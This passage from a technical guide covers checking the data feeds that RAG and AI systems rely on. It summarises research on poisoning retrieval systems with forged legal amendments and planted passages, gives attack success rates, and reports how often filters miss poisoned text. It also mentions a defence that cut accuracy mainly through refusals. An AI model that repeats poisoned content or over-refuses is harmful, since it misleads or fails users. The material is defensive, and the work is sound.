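A model that gives priority to newer law is easy to mislead with a forged amendment. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tested this on a RAG system that answered questions about UK building standards. Given three false notices, each announcing a 2026 amendment, the system repeated the false value as current in all 18 answers. In one case it gave the genuine minimum width for an escape stair, 800 mm, and then said that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Another notice lowered the required height of barriers at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm, which could make a building less safe.

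The automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 answers as fully correct because they still contained the true value. An operator's regression set could fail in the same way, so it has to check both that the right value appears in the answer and that a reader following the answer would use it.

Ordinary false passages were less successful. With five per question, they produced the chosen wrong answer for 33 of 150 questions (22%), compared with about 90% in most of the PoisonedRAG tests. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, which counted an answer only if it also left out the true value. Around half of the answers to poisoned questions no longer gave the true value.

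A list of approved documents kept every false passage out of the prompt, but some false claims still reached the model through short descriptions that the system, LightRAG, writes of the things and relationships it finds in documents. These descriptions do not record their source, so the list could not filter them. A genuine amendment, deliberately left off the list for the experiment, reached the model the same way. Documents therefore have to be approved before they are indexed. Another defence checked each answer against its cited evidence, but on its own it cut accuracy on unpoisoned questions from 90% to 15%, mostly because the system refused to answer.

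The system also confused versions of the law even when no attacker was involved. Eighteen days before genuine amendments took effect, it presented a future rule as current in its answer to one of five test questions. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a rule was in force, but most users would have no reason to ask.

*J&H* (2025) also found that false legal statements in a prompt can mislead models, including one trained specifically for law. These are laboratory results, and neither work documents tampering with a legal database in real use. The missing constitutional text looked suspicious at the time, but the Inspector General did not learn of any wrongdoing or outside influence. A real failure and measured errors therefore support guarding against gaps and wrong versions, but only experiments support guarding against forged law.

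Even a thorough search for past tampering might miss some cases. The Library learned of the gap in the Constitution Annotated from the public, and that site had almost 15 million visitors in fiscal year 2025. A changed number in a regulation that few people read could go unnoticed for much longer.

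## Listing the sources and authenticating each update

An operator can check only the feeds it knows about, so validation starts with an inventory. Feeds the operator subscribed to are easy to list, but others reach the system indirectly, such as the drug codes behind a hospital's alerts or the websites an agent may open. A list of Brigham and Women's own rules, for example, would not have shown that its amiodarone alert depended on another system's codes.

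This is how the entries for the three example feeds might look:

| | Malicious domains | Vaccination rules | Federal statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | URLhaus domain blocklist | CDSi supporting data | United States Code |
| Provider | abuse.ch | CDC | Office of the Law Revision Counsel |
| Upstream source | People who report web addresses | CDC's schedule, normally on ACIP's advice | Acts of Congress |
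| Licence | abuse.ch's terms; check commercial use | US government work, generally free of US copyright | US government work, generally free of US copyright |
| Update schedule | Every five minutes | When recommendations change | Throughout each session of Congress |
| Format | Blocklist for DNS resolvers | Tables | XML |
| Who can contribute | Anyone who logs in | CDC staff | The Office's staff |
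| What the system does with it | Blocks domains automatically | Works out which doses a patient needs | Retrieves passages for legal answers |
| Harm if wrong | A harmless site becomes unreachable, or a malicious one stays reachable | A child misses a dose or gets an unnecessary one | A client follows a rule that does not apply |

The licence matters for security because some providers forbid customers to keep old copies, and without those copies an operator cannot work out later what the system had read. The last three rows help the operator decide how much checking a feed needs. A list that strangers can add to and that software acts on without review needs more checking than one that a lawyer reads before relying on it.

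### Bills of materials for AI systems

Software companies keep a similar list of the components in a program, called a software bill of materials. An AI bill of materials adds the model and its data. In October 2025 guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require and maintain both. It advises them to prefer models whose bill lists the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. The Coalition for Secure AI wants a more detailed record of training data, with each source's exact version, origin and checksum, statistics on its contents, and any processing of the raw data.

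Such a record suits data that stays fixed once training ends. The Australian guidance describes bills of materials for AI as still emerging. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have dataset fields that an operator can adapt to describe a feed. A bill of materials can record who provides a blocklist and where the software fetches it from. But it usually describes a system at release, so a list that changes every five minutes needs a separate version log.

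### Five checks, in order

The operator's software should authenticate each update before the parser opens it, because opening a malformed or enormous file can itself do damage.

| Check | An attack it stops | An attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure transport (HTTPS) | Someone on the network alters the file on its way | An intruder alters the file on the provider's server |
| 2. Hash | A mirror site serves an altered copy | An intruder replaces both the file and the published hash |
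| 3. Signature | Someone without the private key replaces the file and the hash | Someone sends an old file with its genuine signature |
| 4. Version and date | Someone sends an old file | An insider signs a new file with a false entry in it |
| 5. Append-only log | Someone secretly rewrites the record of what the system loaded | A contributor submits a false entry, and the provider publishes it |

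The signature check depends on having the right public key. If the operator downloads the key from the same page as the file, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. Staff should get the key another way when they set up the feed, for instance with the contract, and ask the provider about any unexpected key change. If a check fails, the software should discard the file, keep the last accepted version and alert someone.

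The log should record each update's version, hash, arrival time and signing key, along with the result of every check. To make the log append-only, the software can include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that changing an old record breaks the chain. An intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild the whole chain, so the operator should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

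The May 2025 joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NSA, CISA and their partners recommends that the operator also sign each dataset on arrival and store any lasting change to the data as a new entry, with a note of what changed. The agencies had mainly training data in mind, but an operator can also use its own signature to protect the passages and vectors it makes from a feed, which the provider's signature does not cover. The agencies accept that an append-only store is not always feasible, since operators may need to delete material no longer relevant.

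### Old data with a valid signature

In a replay attack, an attacker sends the operator an older file that the provider signed. A criminal might send last month's blocklist, which did not include the criminal's domain. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the version the operator already has, so that newer ones never arrive. The signature is valid in both cases because nobody has changed the file.

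The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, deals with both attacks. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. In TUF, the provider signs short statements about the files instead of the files themselves, and divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What its statement contains | Where the provider keeps the key |
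|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys to trust for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets statement | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot statement | Online, for automatic signing |

Every statement has a version number and an expiry date. After checking for new root keys, the operator's software downloads the timestamp statement and verifies its signature. If a statement has a lower version number than the last one, the software rejects it as a possible replay attack. If a statement has expired, the software rejects it as a possible freeze attack. It then uses the timestamp statement to check the snapshot statement, the snapshot statement to check the targets statement, and the targets statement to check the file.

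Suppose a provider signs a new timestamp statement every hour and sets it to expire after three hours. An attacker who controls the operator's connection can repeat an old statement or block new ones, but within three hours the software will report that something is wrong. TUF can't guarantee that an update arrives, but it ensures that the operator finds out when one doesn't, provided the operator's clock is right.

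The separate roles limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief with only the timestamp key could put new dates on an old snapshot statement and prolong a freeze until that statement expired, but could not get a false file accepted. For the more powerful roles, the provider can require several signatures, so one stolen key is not enough.

The snapshot statement also prevents what The Update Framework's *Security* page calls a mix-and-match attack, in which the victim receives genuine files that were never current at the same time. For example, a vaccination engine that combined CDC's newest tables with an older logic specification might calculate the wrong dates, even though CDC had published both.

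Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes the constant re-signing, or "heartbeats", as by far the most controversial part of the design because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Heartbeats are more useful for a knowledge feed, where it is often unclear why nothing has changed. There may have been nothing to update, the site may be down, as the US Code's was in October 2026, or someone may be blocking the connection. A fresh heartbeat rules out the last two. A hospital could not have learned from it that ACIP had stopped meeting, because a server can keep signing the same schedule indefinitely.

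TUF suits statutes better than fast-moving blocklists. It forbids automated keys for any role that users ultimately rely on for the files themselves, but signing a blocklist update every five minutes with an offline key is impractical. The list's provider would have to break the rule, although it could limit the damage by creating a key that is valid only for that list.

If a provider doesn't use TUF, the operator can still refuse any version older than the last one it accepted. It can also set a maximum age for each feed in the inventory and raise an alert when a feed exceeds that age. A legitimate return to older rules will pass the version check if the provider gives it a new version number, as CDC did when version 4.65 restored earlier rules for influenza vaccine.

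### What providers sign

To authenticate threat intelligence, operators often have little more than a checksum, such as the one abuse.ch provides for ClamAV, or the HTTPS connection that TAXII uses. HTTPS doesn't give the operator proof of where a stored copy came from.

The CDC gives each release of its vaccination tables a version number. A hospital can compare its download with the copies that the American Immunization Registry Association planned to preserve. If they match, it is unlikely that someone altered the file on only one of the two servers. If a release has no signature, the hospital can at least sign its own copy when it arrives.

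Requirements are strictest in law. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, approved the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) in July 2011. A state that adopts it must give users a way to verify that its official electronic texts are unaltered, preserve those texts and keep them available to the public. An authenticated text is legally presumed accurate, both in that state and in others that have adopted the act.

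By April 2026, 22 states, Washington, D.C. and the US Virgin Islands had adopted UELMA, according to *UELMA Enactments* from the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL). Thirteen of these 24 jurisdictions expected no cost, while California budgeted $135,000 to $165,000 to set up its system and $40,000 to $70,000 a year to run it. The act's coverage also varies. In Texas, it applies to the constitution, the laws passed in each session and agency rules, but AALL does not list the state's codes, which a legal assistant would most likely search.

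The act prescribes no method of authentication (Library of Congress, 2013). A state might therefore choose one that works for a person reading a web page but not for a program downloading thousands of sections. An operator also needs to check which file a signature covers. If a publisher signs the PDF but the parser loads the XML, the signature does not protect the text the model receives.

The Archive Framework (TAF) is designed for this kind of publishing. The nonprofit Open Law Library created it in 2019 with a research group at New York University, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026). It combines TUF with Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, by Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues, explains that TAF ties each signed state of the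 collection to legal dates set by the publisher. A user can therefore retrieve the law as it stood on a given day and verify that version. Fourteen US jurisdictions use TAF, including Maryland and Washington, D.C.

Vaderna and colleagues designed TAF to withstand an attacker with full control of the server that hosts the law. Such an attacker cannot forge a signed version but might hide the most recent ones. In slides on the system, Vaderna (2026) proposes that users compare copies held by several institutions, because a copy missing recent versions would differ from the others.

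### Signatures that may have to change

A signature is useful only as long as nobody can forge it. In the joint guidance, the agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Their advice is for data used to train or fine-tune a model, or to change its parameters in other ways, but a forged signature on a feed could do just as much harm.

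The matter became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still urged businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

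On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

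The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so an operator cannot tell whether a particular feed's signatures are at risk. The operator can record in the inventory which algorithm each provider uses and ask when the provider will replace it. The NSA advises organisations to begin with an inventory of the cryptography they depend on, including digital signatures. TUF's reference implementation uses the older schemes RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA, but providers can use others.

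Signature schemes that their designers call quantum-resistant can still have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one such scheme. The attack affected no systems in use. Providers would do better to choose a scheme that NIST has standardised and to make sure they can replace it.

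Legal archives need particular care because people rely on old versions of laws for decades. Anyone who learned to forge an older signature type could produce a false version of a 2019 statute that appeared to date from 2019. An archive can guard against this by re-signing its genuine copies with a post-quantum scheme before such forgeries become possible.

### Authentic but wrong

Even an unforgeable signature proves only who sent an entry, not whether it is true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes in its October guidance that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication. According to the joint guidance, content credentials (signed information about a file's origin and edits) also cannot by themselves show that the file's content is true.

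A signature on the suspended vaccination schedule, or on the Library of Congress's faulty file of the Constitution, would have been valid. In the joint guidance, the agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no *known* compromised data. The Library could have honestly issued such a certificate on the morning of the error, because nobody had noticed the error yet.

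When an authenticated entry turns out to be false, the signature and the log still show which provider to contact, when the entry arrived and which other entries came in the same update.

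## Testing an update in a sandbox and releasing it in stages

To find a fault in an authentic update before users do, an operator has to load the update into a sandbox, an isolated copy of the AI system, and see what changes. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. Quarantine the update by storing it where the live system cannot read it.
2. Check its format, and check that its values fall within plausible ranges.
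3. List every entry that has changed since the last snapshot.
4. Screen the changed entries for hidden instructions and poisoned text.
5. Load the update into an isolated copy of the system that has no power to act.
6. Rerun the regression set.
7. Write new questions from the changed entries and ask those too.
8. Compare the answers with those the system gives from the old snapshot.
9. Release the update in stages, starting with a few users or machines.

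Staff cannot write test questions for each update to a blocklist that changes every five minutes, so software has to generate the tests and run the whole sequence of testing and staged release. For example, it can look up each newly listed domain in a record of the sites that employees use.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike applied most of these steps to its software, but fewer to the data its software reads. Its product, Falcon, includes a "sensor" that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of attack. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which describes the behaviour the sensor should look for, went to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day. Senior vice president Adam Meyers testified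 that content updates had "not previously been treated as code" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released that February. That version introduced a new type of detection rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The definition of the rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the first four rules that CrowdStrike released, in March and April.

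On 19 July, CrowdStrike published two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A validation program checked the rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. In an ordinary program, this error might have crashed only that program, but the sensor works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed.

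CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of Windows machines according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call systems failed. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

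Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. At first, technicians had to restore those machines by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online.

The outage was an accident. Meyers testified that it was not a cyberattack and that AI had not decided to release the update. The update's content consisted of pattern-matching rules, separate from the sensor's AI models, so no language model was at fault. The case still applies to knowledge feeds because the harm came from authentic data that a provider sent automatically to working systems.

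The company's analysis lists six findings, each with a fix:

| What let the fault through | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code | Its build tools have compared them since 27 July |
| The sensor did not check where the list ended | It added that check on 25 July |
| The tests always had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific value in every field |
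| The validator assumed 21 values | New checks, planned for 19 August |
| The company stress-tested a rule type once, not each new rule | It tests every new rule |
| All customers received content at once | Content goes out in stages, and customers can delay it |

Any of the first five changes would probably have prevented the crash. The sixth would have confined it to a small group of machines. Representative Eric Swalwell said at the hearing that the security firm Symantec had begun releasing updates incrementally after a similar failure in 2007.

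### From quarantine to a list of changes

The file that goes live should be exactly the one staff tested. If the software downloads the update again at release, the second copy may differ. The operator can prevent this by releasing the quarantined copy after checking that its hash matches the one recorded before testing.

Format checks cover the type of each field, the permitted categories and the number of entries. A count of sections would have shown that Article I in the Constitution Annotated was missing its last two. Range checks will catch an interval of 800 weeks between vaccine doses, but not a wrong interval that is plausible. These checks should use the live system's parser. CrowdStrike's validator and sensor expected different numbers of values, so passing the validator was little evidence of how the sensor would behave.

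Software lists the changes by matching entries on their permanent identifiers and sorting them into added, removed and altered. It should compare the extracted fields, because a publisher that reformats its file may alter every line without changing any content. The operator should also compare the passages in the new index with those in the old one, in case the parser now drops text or splits it differently. Removed entries need particular attention, since users seldom report that an entry is missing. The list will not show a false entry carried over unchanged from the last snapshot.

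### Screening the changed entries

Filters for poisoned text can help staff decide which entries to read first. A recent filter, described by Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) in *TRIS*, applies up to three checks to the passages a search returns, before they reach the language model.

The first check converts the passages into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups by similarity, and keeps the largest group. The second check discards any passage whose opening words closely match the user's question. The third check, which is optional, prompts a language model to answer the question without the passages, then discards any passage that strongly contradicts that answer unless there is evidence of a genuine update.

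The researchers tested the filter against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts and 50 retrieved passages per question:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack or filter | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers, under attack with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

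Most of the improvement came from the second check, which on its own cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. It works because the planted texts begin by repeating the question. When Munir and colleagues reworded those openings, the first two checks caught only about half of the planted texts. They also removed roughly 12 to 15 of the 45 or so harmless passages per question, a false-alarm rate of 27% to 32%. The attack then succeeded for 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Adding the third check cut the Natural Questions rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

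TRIS is a poor fit for many knowledge feeds. Its third check depends on what the model already knows, and it abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training, although the other two checks still removed the planted texts. When the system retrieved only five passages, the grouping became unreliable and attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time. The tests also provide little evidence about attacks like CorruptRAG, which needs only one text, because a single planted text never succeeded in this set-up even without the filter. The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model.

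A filter can also scan the whole database for malicious documents, so it can check an update before anyone queries it. *CleanBase* (2026) does this, but its miss rate depends on how closely the malicious documents resemble one another, so it may miss a lone false entry. Its false alarms did little damage in tests because other documents held the same information. But a statute usually appears only once in a feed, so deleting it by mistake would leave a gap.

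Developers often summarise a detector's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malicious item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. *ControlNet* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC above 0.909 for a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which an operator renting its model usually cannot see. But an AUROC does not show how many attacks a detector misses at a given alarm threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) retested a filter called RAGuard and found that it missed 19% of planted passages with the telltale opening that the attack's code inserts, and 76% without it. Some other defences missed almost no attacks, but only because they also blocked most of the harmless documents.

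Filters can lose correct answers even when nobody is attacking. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested a defence called KeywordAgg on 200 clean questions from Natural Questions. Without the defence, an independent judge confirmed 92 answers as correct. With it, 17 correct answers were lost.

Suppose an update changes 2,000 entries, one of them poisoned, and a filter has a 5% false-alarm rate. The filter will flag about 100 harmless entries and may miss the poisoned one. The operator should therefore have a person read the flagged entries and also test the rest.

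### The isolated copy and its regression set

The sandbox needs the same model, settings and search software as the live system, but no live passwords and no outgoing connections. A blocking program only records what it would have blocked, and a vaccination engine works on invented patients. An agent gets dummy tools that log each call without carrying it out. If it tries to send an email when asked about a statute, the update may contain a hidden instruction. The sandbox also needs its own memory and store of saved answers, or the test could contaminate the live system.

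A regression set tests the feed only if the system needs the feed to answer. Otherwise, a model could pass the test by reciting the missing part of the Constitution from memory. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, avoided this by asking each question ten times with and without the documents. They kept only the questions that the model consistently got right with the documents and wrong without them. An operator can build its own set in the same way, and a hospital can add CDC's test cases for vaccination rules.

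The stored answers also go out of date. When a legislature changes a deadline, the software will mark the correct new answer as an error because it doesn't match the one in the regression set. Each question should therefore be tagged with the entries its answer depends on. If one of those entries appears in the list of changes, a person has to confirm the new answer before the software tests against it.

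### How many questions would find a false entry

Suppose an update corrupts a share *f* of the answers that users might ask for, and a tester picks *n* questions at random. Each question misses the corruption with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 300 questions, that gives:

| Share of answers corrupted | Chance that 300 questions find one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
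|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

A test of 300 random questions will usually reveal a broken parser or a missing title of the Code, but it will almost always miss a single dose or deadline that a forger has changed.

The test questions have to come from the list of changes. Suppose an update alters 40 of a legal code's 60,000 sections, and one of the alterations is false. A random sample of 300 sections has a 0.5% chance of including that section, whereas asking one question about each altered section is certain to cover it.

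A test can cover the false section and still miss the error. If the tester takes the expected answer from the updated entry, the system will repeat the false deadline and pass. The expected answer has to come from outside the feed, for instance from the act as the legislature published it. The formula also assumes that a corrupted answer appears every time someone asks. If it appears only half the time, the effective value of *f* is halved, so testers should ask each question more than once and in different words.

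### Comparing old and new answers

When a test question has no stored answer, the operator may still know whether an update should change the system's answer. An amendment to a tax deadline should change answers about that deadline but not answers about speed limits. Software engineers use the term metamorphic testing for checking the relation between two results without knowing whether either is correct.

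Kim and colleagues made 28,500 controlled changes to RAG systems built on financial documents and invented stories. Some changes, such as adding irrelevant sentences or dividing the text differently, should usually have left the answer unchanged. Others contradicted a fact and should have changed the answer. Depending on the dataset and where the researchers made the change, 4.9% to 10.2% of the results did not match these expectations. Contradictory statements had the highest failure rate, at 12% to 28% when inserted into the source documents.

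Metamorphic testing detected wrong answers with F1 scores of at least 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the best metric in RAGAS, a common set of automatic quality scores. RAGAS assesses one answer at a time, partly by checking whether the retrieved text supports it, so a false answer can score well if it comes from a false entry. Metamorphic testing also has a limitation. It checks whether the system follows its feed, so a system that adopts a forged amendment passes, and staff still have to check the feed's content.

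Language models also vary their answers when nothing has changed. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, corrects for this by asking each question twice before an update and twice after it:

excess change = disagreement between snapshots − disagreement within a snapshot

The experiment expanded a searchable collection of web pages to seven times as many parts and used 400 questions to compare answers from the old and new snapshots. The answers disagreed in meaning 21.125% of the time, but even answers from the same snapshot disagreed 10.875% of the time. The difference was 10.25 percentage points, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested.

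Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, which hid most of the changes in the system's answers. For 40 questions, the system gave one answer twice before the expansion and a different answer twice afterwards. When asked about Darth Vader's ship, for example, it changed its answer from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*. For 35 of the 40, the change did not affect the accuracy score because none of the four answers matched the reference answer. Other changes were improvements, as when the system named an actor it could not identify before.

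This was a far larger change than most feed updates, and both models tested came from DeepSeek, so the 10-point figure is not a standard for other systems. An operator can still use the method, and should first investigate answers that changed consistently even though the list of changes includes no entry they depend on.

### How a sandbox can mislead

CrowdStrike's wildcard tests passed because they never accessed the faulty field. Poisoning tests can also miss a weakness if an operator takes the examples from published research. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a trial on 156,777 technical documents from a network security company. The search never returned attack texts written for a general security collection, but it ranked texts tailored to the company's documents first or second in all three scenarios. Three scenarios are few, but they show that a system can look safe simply because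 the test texts didn't suit it. A better test uses false entries that copy the feed's format and vocabulary.

A web server could also send a correct page to the operator's test machine and a false one to the live system, much as in split-view poisoning. Releasing the quarantined copy prevents this for files, but not for links that an agent opens while it works. The operator can save the linked pages during testing and make the agent read the saved copies.

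Sandbox tests can miss changes that have not yet taken effect. If a statute takes effect on 1 July and the operator tests the update in March, a system that filters by date will ignore the new text, and every test will pass. The system then starts using the untested text in July, because no new update triggers another test. Testers should set the sandbox's clock to dates before and after each change takes effect and rerun the questions that depend on it.

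Some entries, such as a warning about a software flaw disclosed this morning, are too new for anyone to know whether they are correct. An expert may be able to check the warning by examining the software. If no one can, the operator should record the entry as unverified, so that a later reviewer doesn't take "no errors found" to mean that someone confirmed it.

The sandbox may also differ from the live system, as the Library of Congress's test server sometimes did. Running the regression set on both before loading the update will reveal many of these differences.

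### Releasing the update in stages

Three months after the CrowdStrike outage, the US agencies CISA and FBI, with Australia's ACSC, published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers. It covers configuration changes as well as code, and recommends that a company's own staff use an update first, followed by a small group of customers and then larger groups, with an emergency stop to halt the release. The agencies say that many of the same phases apply, in modified form, to organisations that deploy updates on their own systems.

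A hospital could release an update to one clinic first, and a law firm to one team. The first group should resemble the rest, because a clinic that treats only adults would not reveal a fault in the childhood vaccination rules. It is also better to assign the update by team than by request, so that one person doesn't get different answers to the same question within an hour.

Before the release starts, staff need to decide what would stop it. For a blocklist, the trigger could be a jump in blocked connections or complaints. For a vaccination engine, it could be an unexplained fall in the number of reminders per hundred patients. CrowdStrike now waits at each stage while it collects data from customers' machines. Its customers can receive content early, wait for general availability, delay it further or refuse it. Meyers warned that those who wait have protection that is less up to date. How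 long to wait depends on how much harm a delay could do, which varies widely between feeds.

Staged release works best for faults that users notice quickly. A crashing computer is obvious within minutes, so even a small first group would have exposed CrowdStrike's error. A wrong deadline in a legal answer is much less obvious, and users, like testers, are unlikely to encounter a rare error. If the first group asks 1,000 questions a day and one possible answer in 100,000 is corrupted, there is about a 1% chance each day that anyone in the group receives a corrupted answer, and that person would still have to notice the error.

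## Comparing an update with other providers

A sandbox test shows how an update changes the system's answers, but not whether the changed entries are true. Other providers' data can supply some of that evidence. The comparison has four steps:

1. Match entries that make the same claim, even if the providers write them differently.
2. Classify each new entry as agreed, contradicted or found in one source only.
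3. Trace where the agreeing providers got the entry, and count those that share an upstream source as one.
4. Accept the entry, hold it and check again later, or escalate it to a person.

Agreement between independent sources is a good reason to accept an entry, and contradiction a good reason to escalate it. Entries found in only one source are harder to judge, and in threat intelligence they are usually the majority.

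### Matching entries that mean the same thing

Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors in *A different cup of TI?* (2020). They first removed "http://" and "https://" from web addresses but kept "www", because an address can lead somewhere different with "www" than without it. A file has a different hash under each hash function, so they compared files by MD5 hash only. They also had to reconcile the vendors' names for attacker groups, since the same group may appear as Deep Panda, APT19 or KungFu Kittens. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) warns that some matches between group names may be wrong even after this kind of clean-up.

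Identical entries in two feeds can also mean different things. One feed may list a network address for sending spam, and another may list it for scanning other people's machines for weaknesses. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) therefore sorts feeds by type of threat before comparing them.

Dates also matter because indicators are short-lived. When a feed gave no end date, Li and colleagues treated its entries as valid for 30 days. Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days, which finds more matches but may link unrelated events.

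In a vaccination feed, the minimum and recommended intervals between two doses are separate values, and software should not compare one with the other. Eight weeks is also not quite the same as two months. Matching a statute requires the section number and the date that version was in force.

### How little threat feeds overlap

Li and colleagues defined six measures for comparing feeds:

| Measure | Meaning |
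|---|---|
| Volume | Number of entries in the feed |
| Differential contribution | Share of the feed's entries that a second feed lacks |
| Exclusive contribution | Share of the feed's entries that no other feed has |
| Latency | Delay between an entry's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one |
| Accuracy | Share of the feed's entries that belong there |
| Coverage | Share of the threats the feed is meant to list that it does list |

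The differential contribution of feed *A* relative to feed *B* is |*A* \ *B*| / |*A*|, the fraction of *A*'s entries that are not in *B*. The result depends on which feed comes first. If *A* has 100 entries, *B* has 1,000 and they share 10, the differential contribution is 90% for *A* relative to *B* and 99% for *B* relative to *A*.

From December 2017 to July 2018, Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of network addresses. Of the addresses listed for scanning, 73% appeared in only one scanning feed. The share was 88% for password-guessing attacks and above 97% for the other four types of threat. Data from 2016 showed a similar pattern.

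Bouwman and colleagues found less overlap than they expected between two paid vendors that covered the same topics and both claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups. On average, the vendors shared only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for these groups, depending on the type of indicator, and the highest figure for any group was 21%. Across the whole feeds in a later five-month period, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year at the time, so a second subscription would have been expensive and would have confirmed only a small fraction of the first feed.

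Low overlap could mean that the feeds are full of errors, or that each provider sees only a small part of what attackers do. Li and colleagues tested this for the scanning feeds with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where most incoming traffic comes from scanners. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. But about 85% of the addresses in the feeds also appeared in the telescope's data. If the 73% figure also held for those three months, at least about four-fifths of the single-source entries were correct by this test.

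In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (August 2026), Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues examined which public sources had published anything linked to each of 54 confirmed attacks on power companies, hospitals and other essential services between 2010 and 2024. Public research from major security companies covered 42 of the attacks, and US government alerts covered 15. Together they covered 50 (92.6%). Adding MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malicious files, raised the total to 52 (96.3%).

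An attack counts toward those percentages if at least one source covered it. The first two sources overlapped on only seven attacks (42 + 15 − 50), so a rule that required both would have confirmed 13% of the attacks. The researchers also included only attacks with at least one public trace, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks that left none.

Emeksiz and colleagues also looked at 12 control cases, mostly serious software flaws with no publicly reported harm. The National Vulnerability Database covered 11 of them. If two vulnerability databases list the same flaw, that is evidence that the flaw exists, but not that anyone is exploiting it.

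Other providers are least likely to confirm an update when the threat is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat) studied a large community that shared lists of malicious domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection services had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media. Six public feeds were each missing between 83.0% and 99.6% of these indicators. The paper presents this as a sign that the system gives early warning, but an indicator can also be missing from other feeds because it is false.

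### What absence and contradiction show

If a feed delivers 1,000 new entries and a second provider lists 4% of them, a rule that accepts only entries found in both feeds will accept 40 and reject 960.

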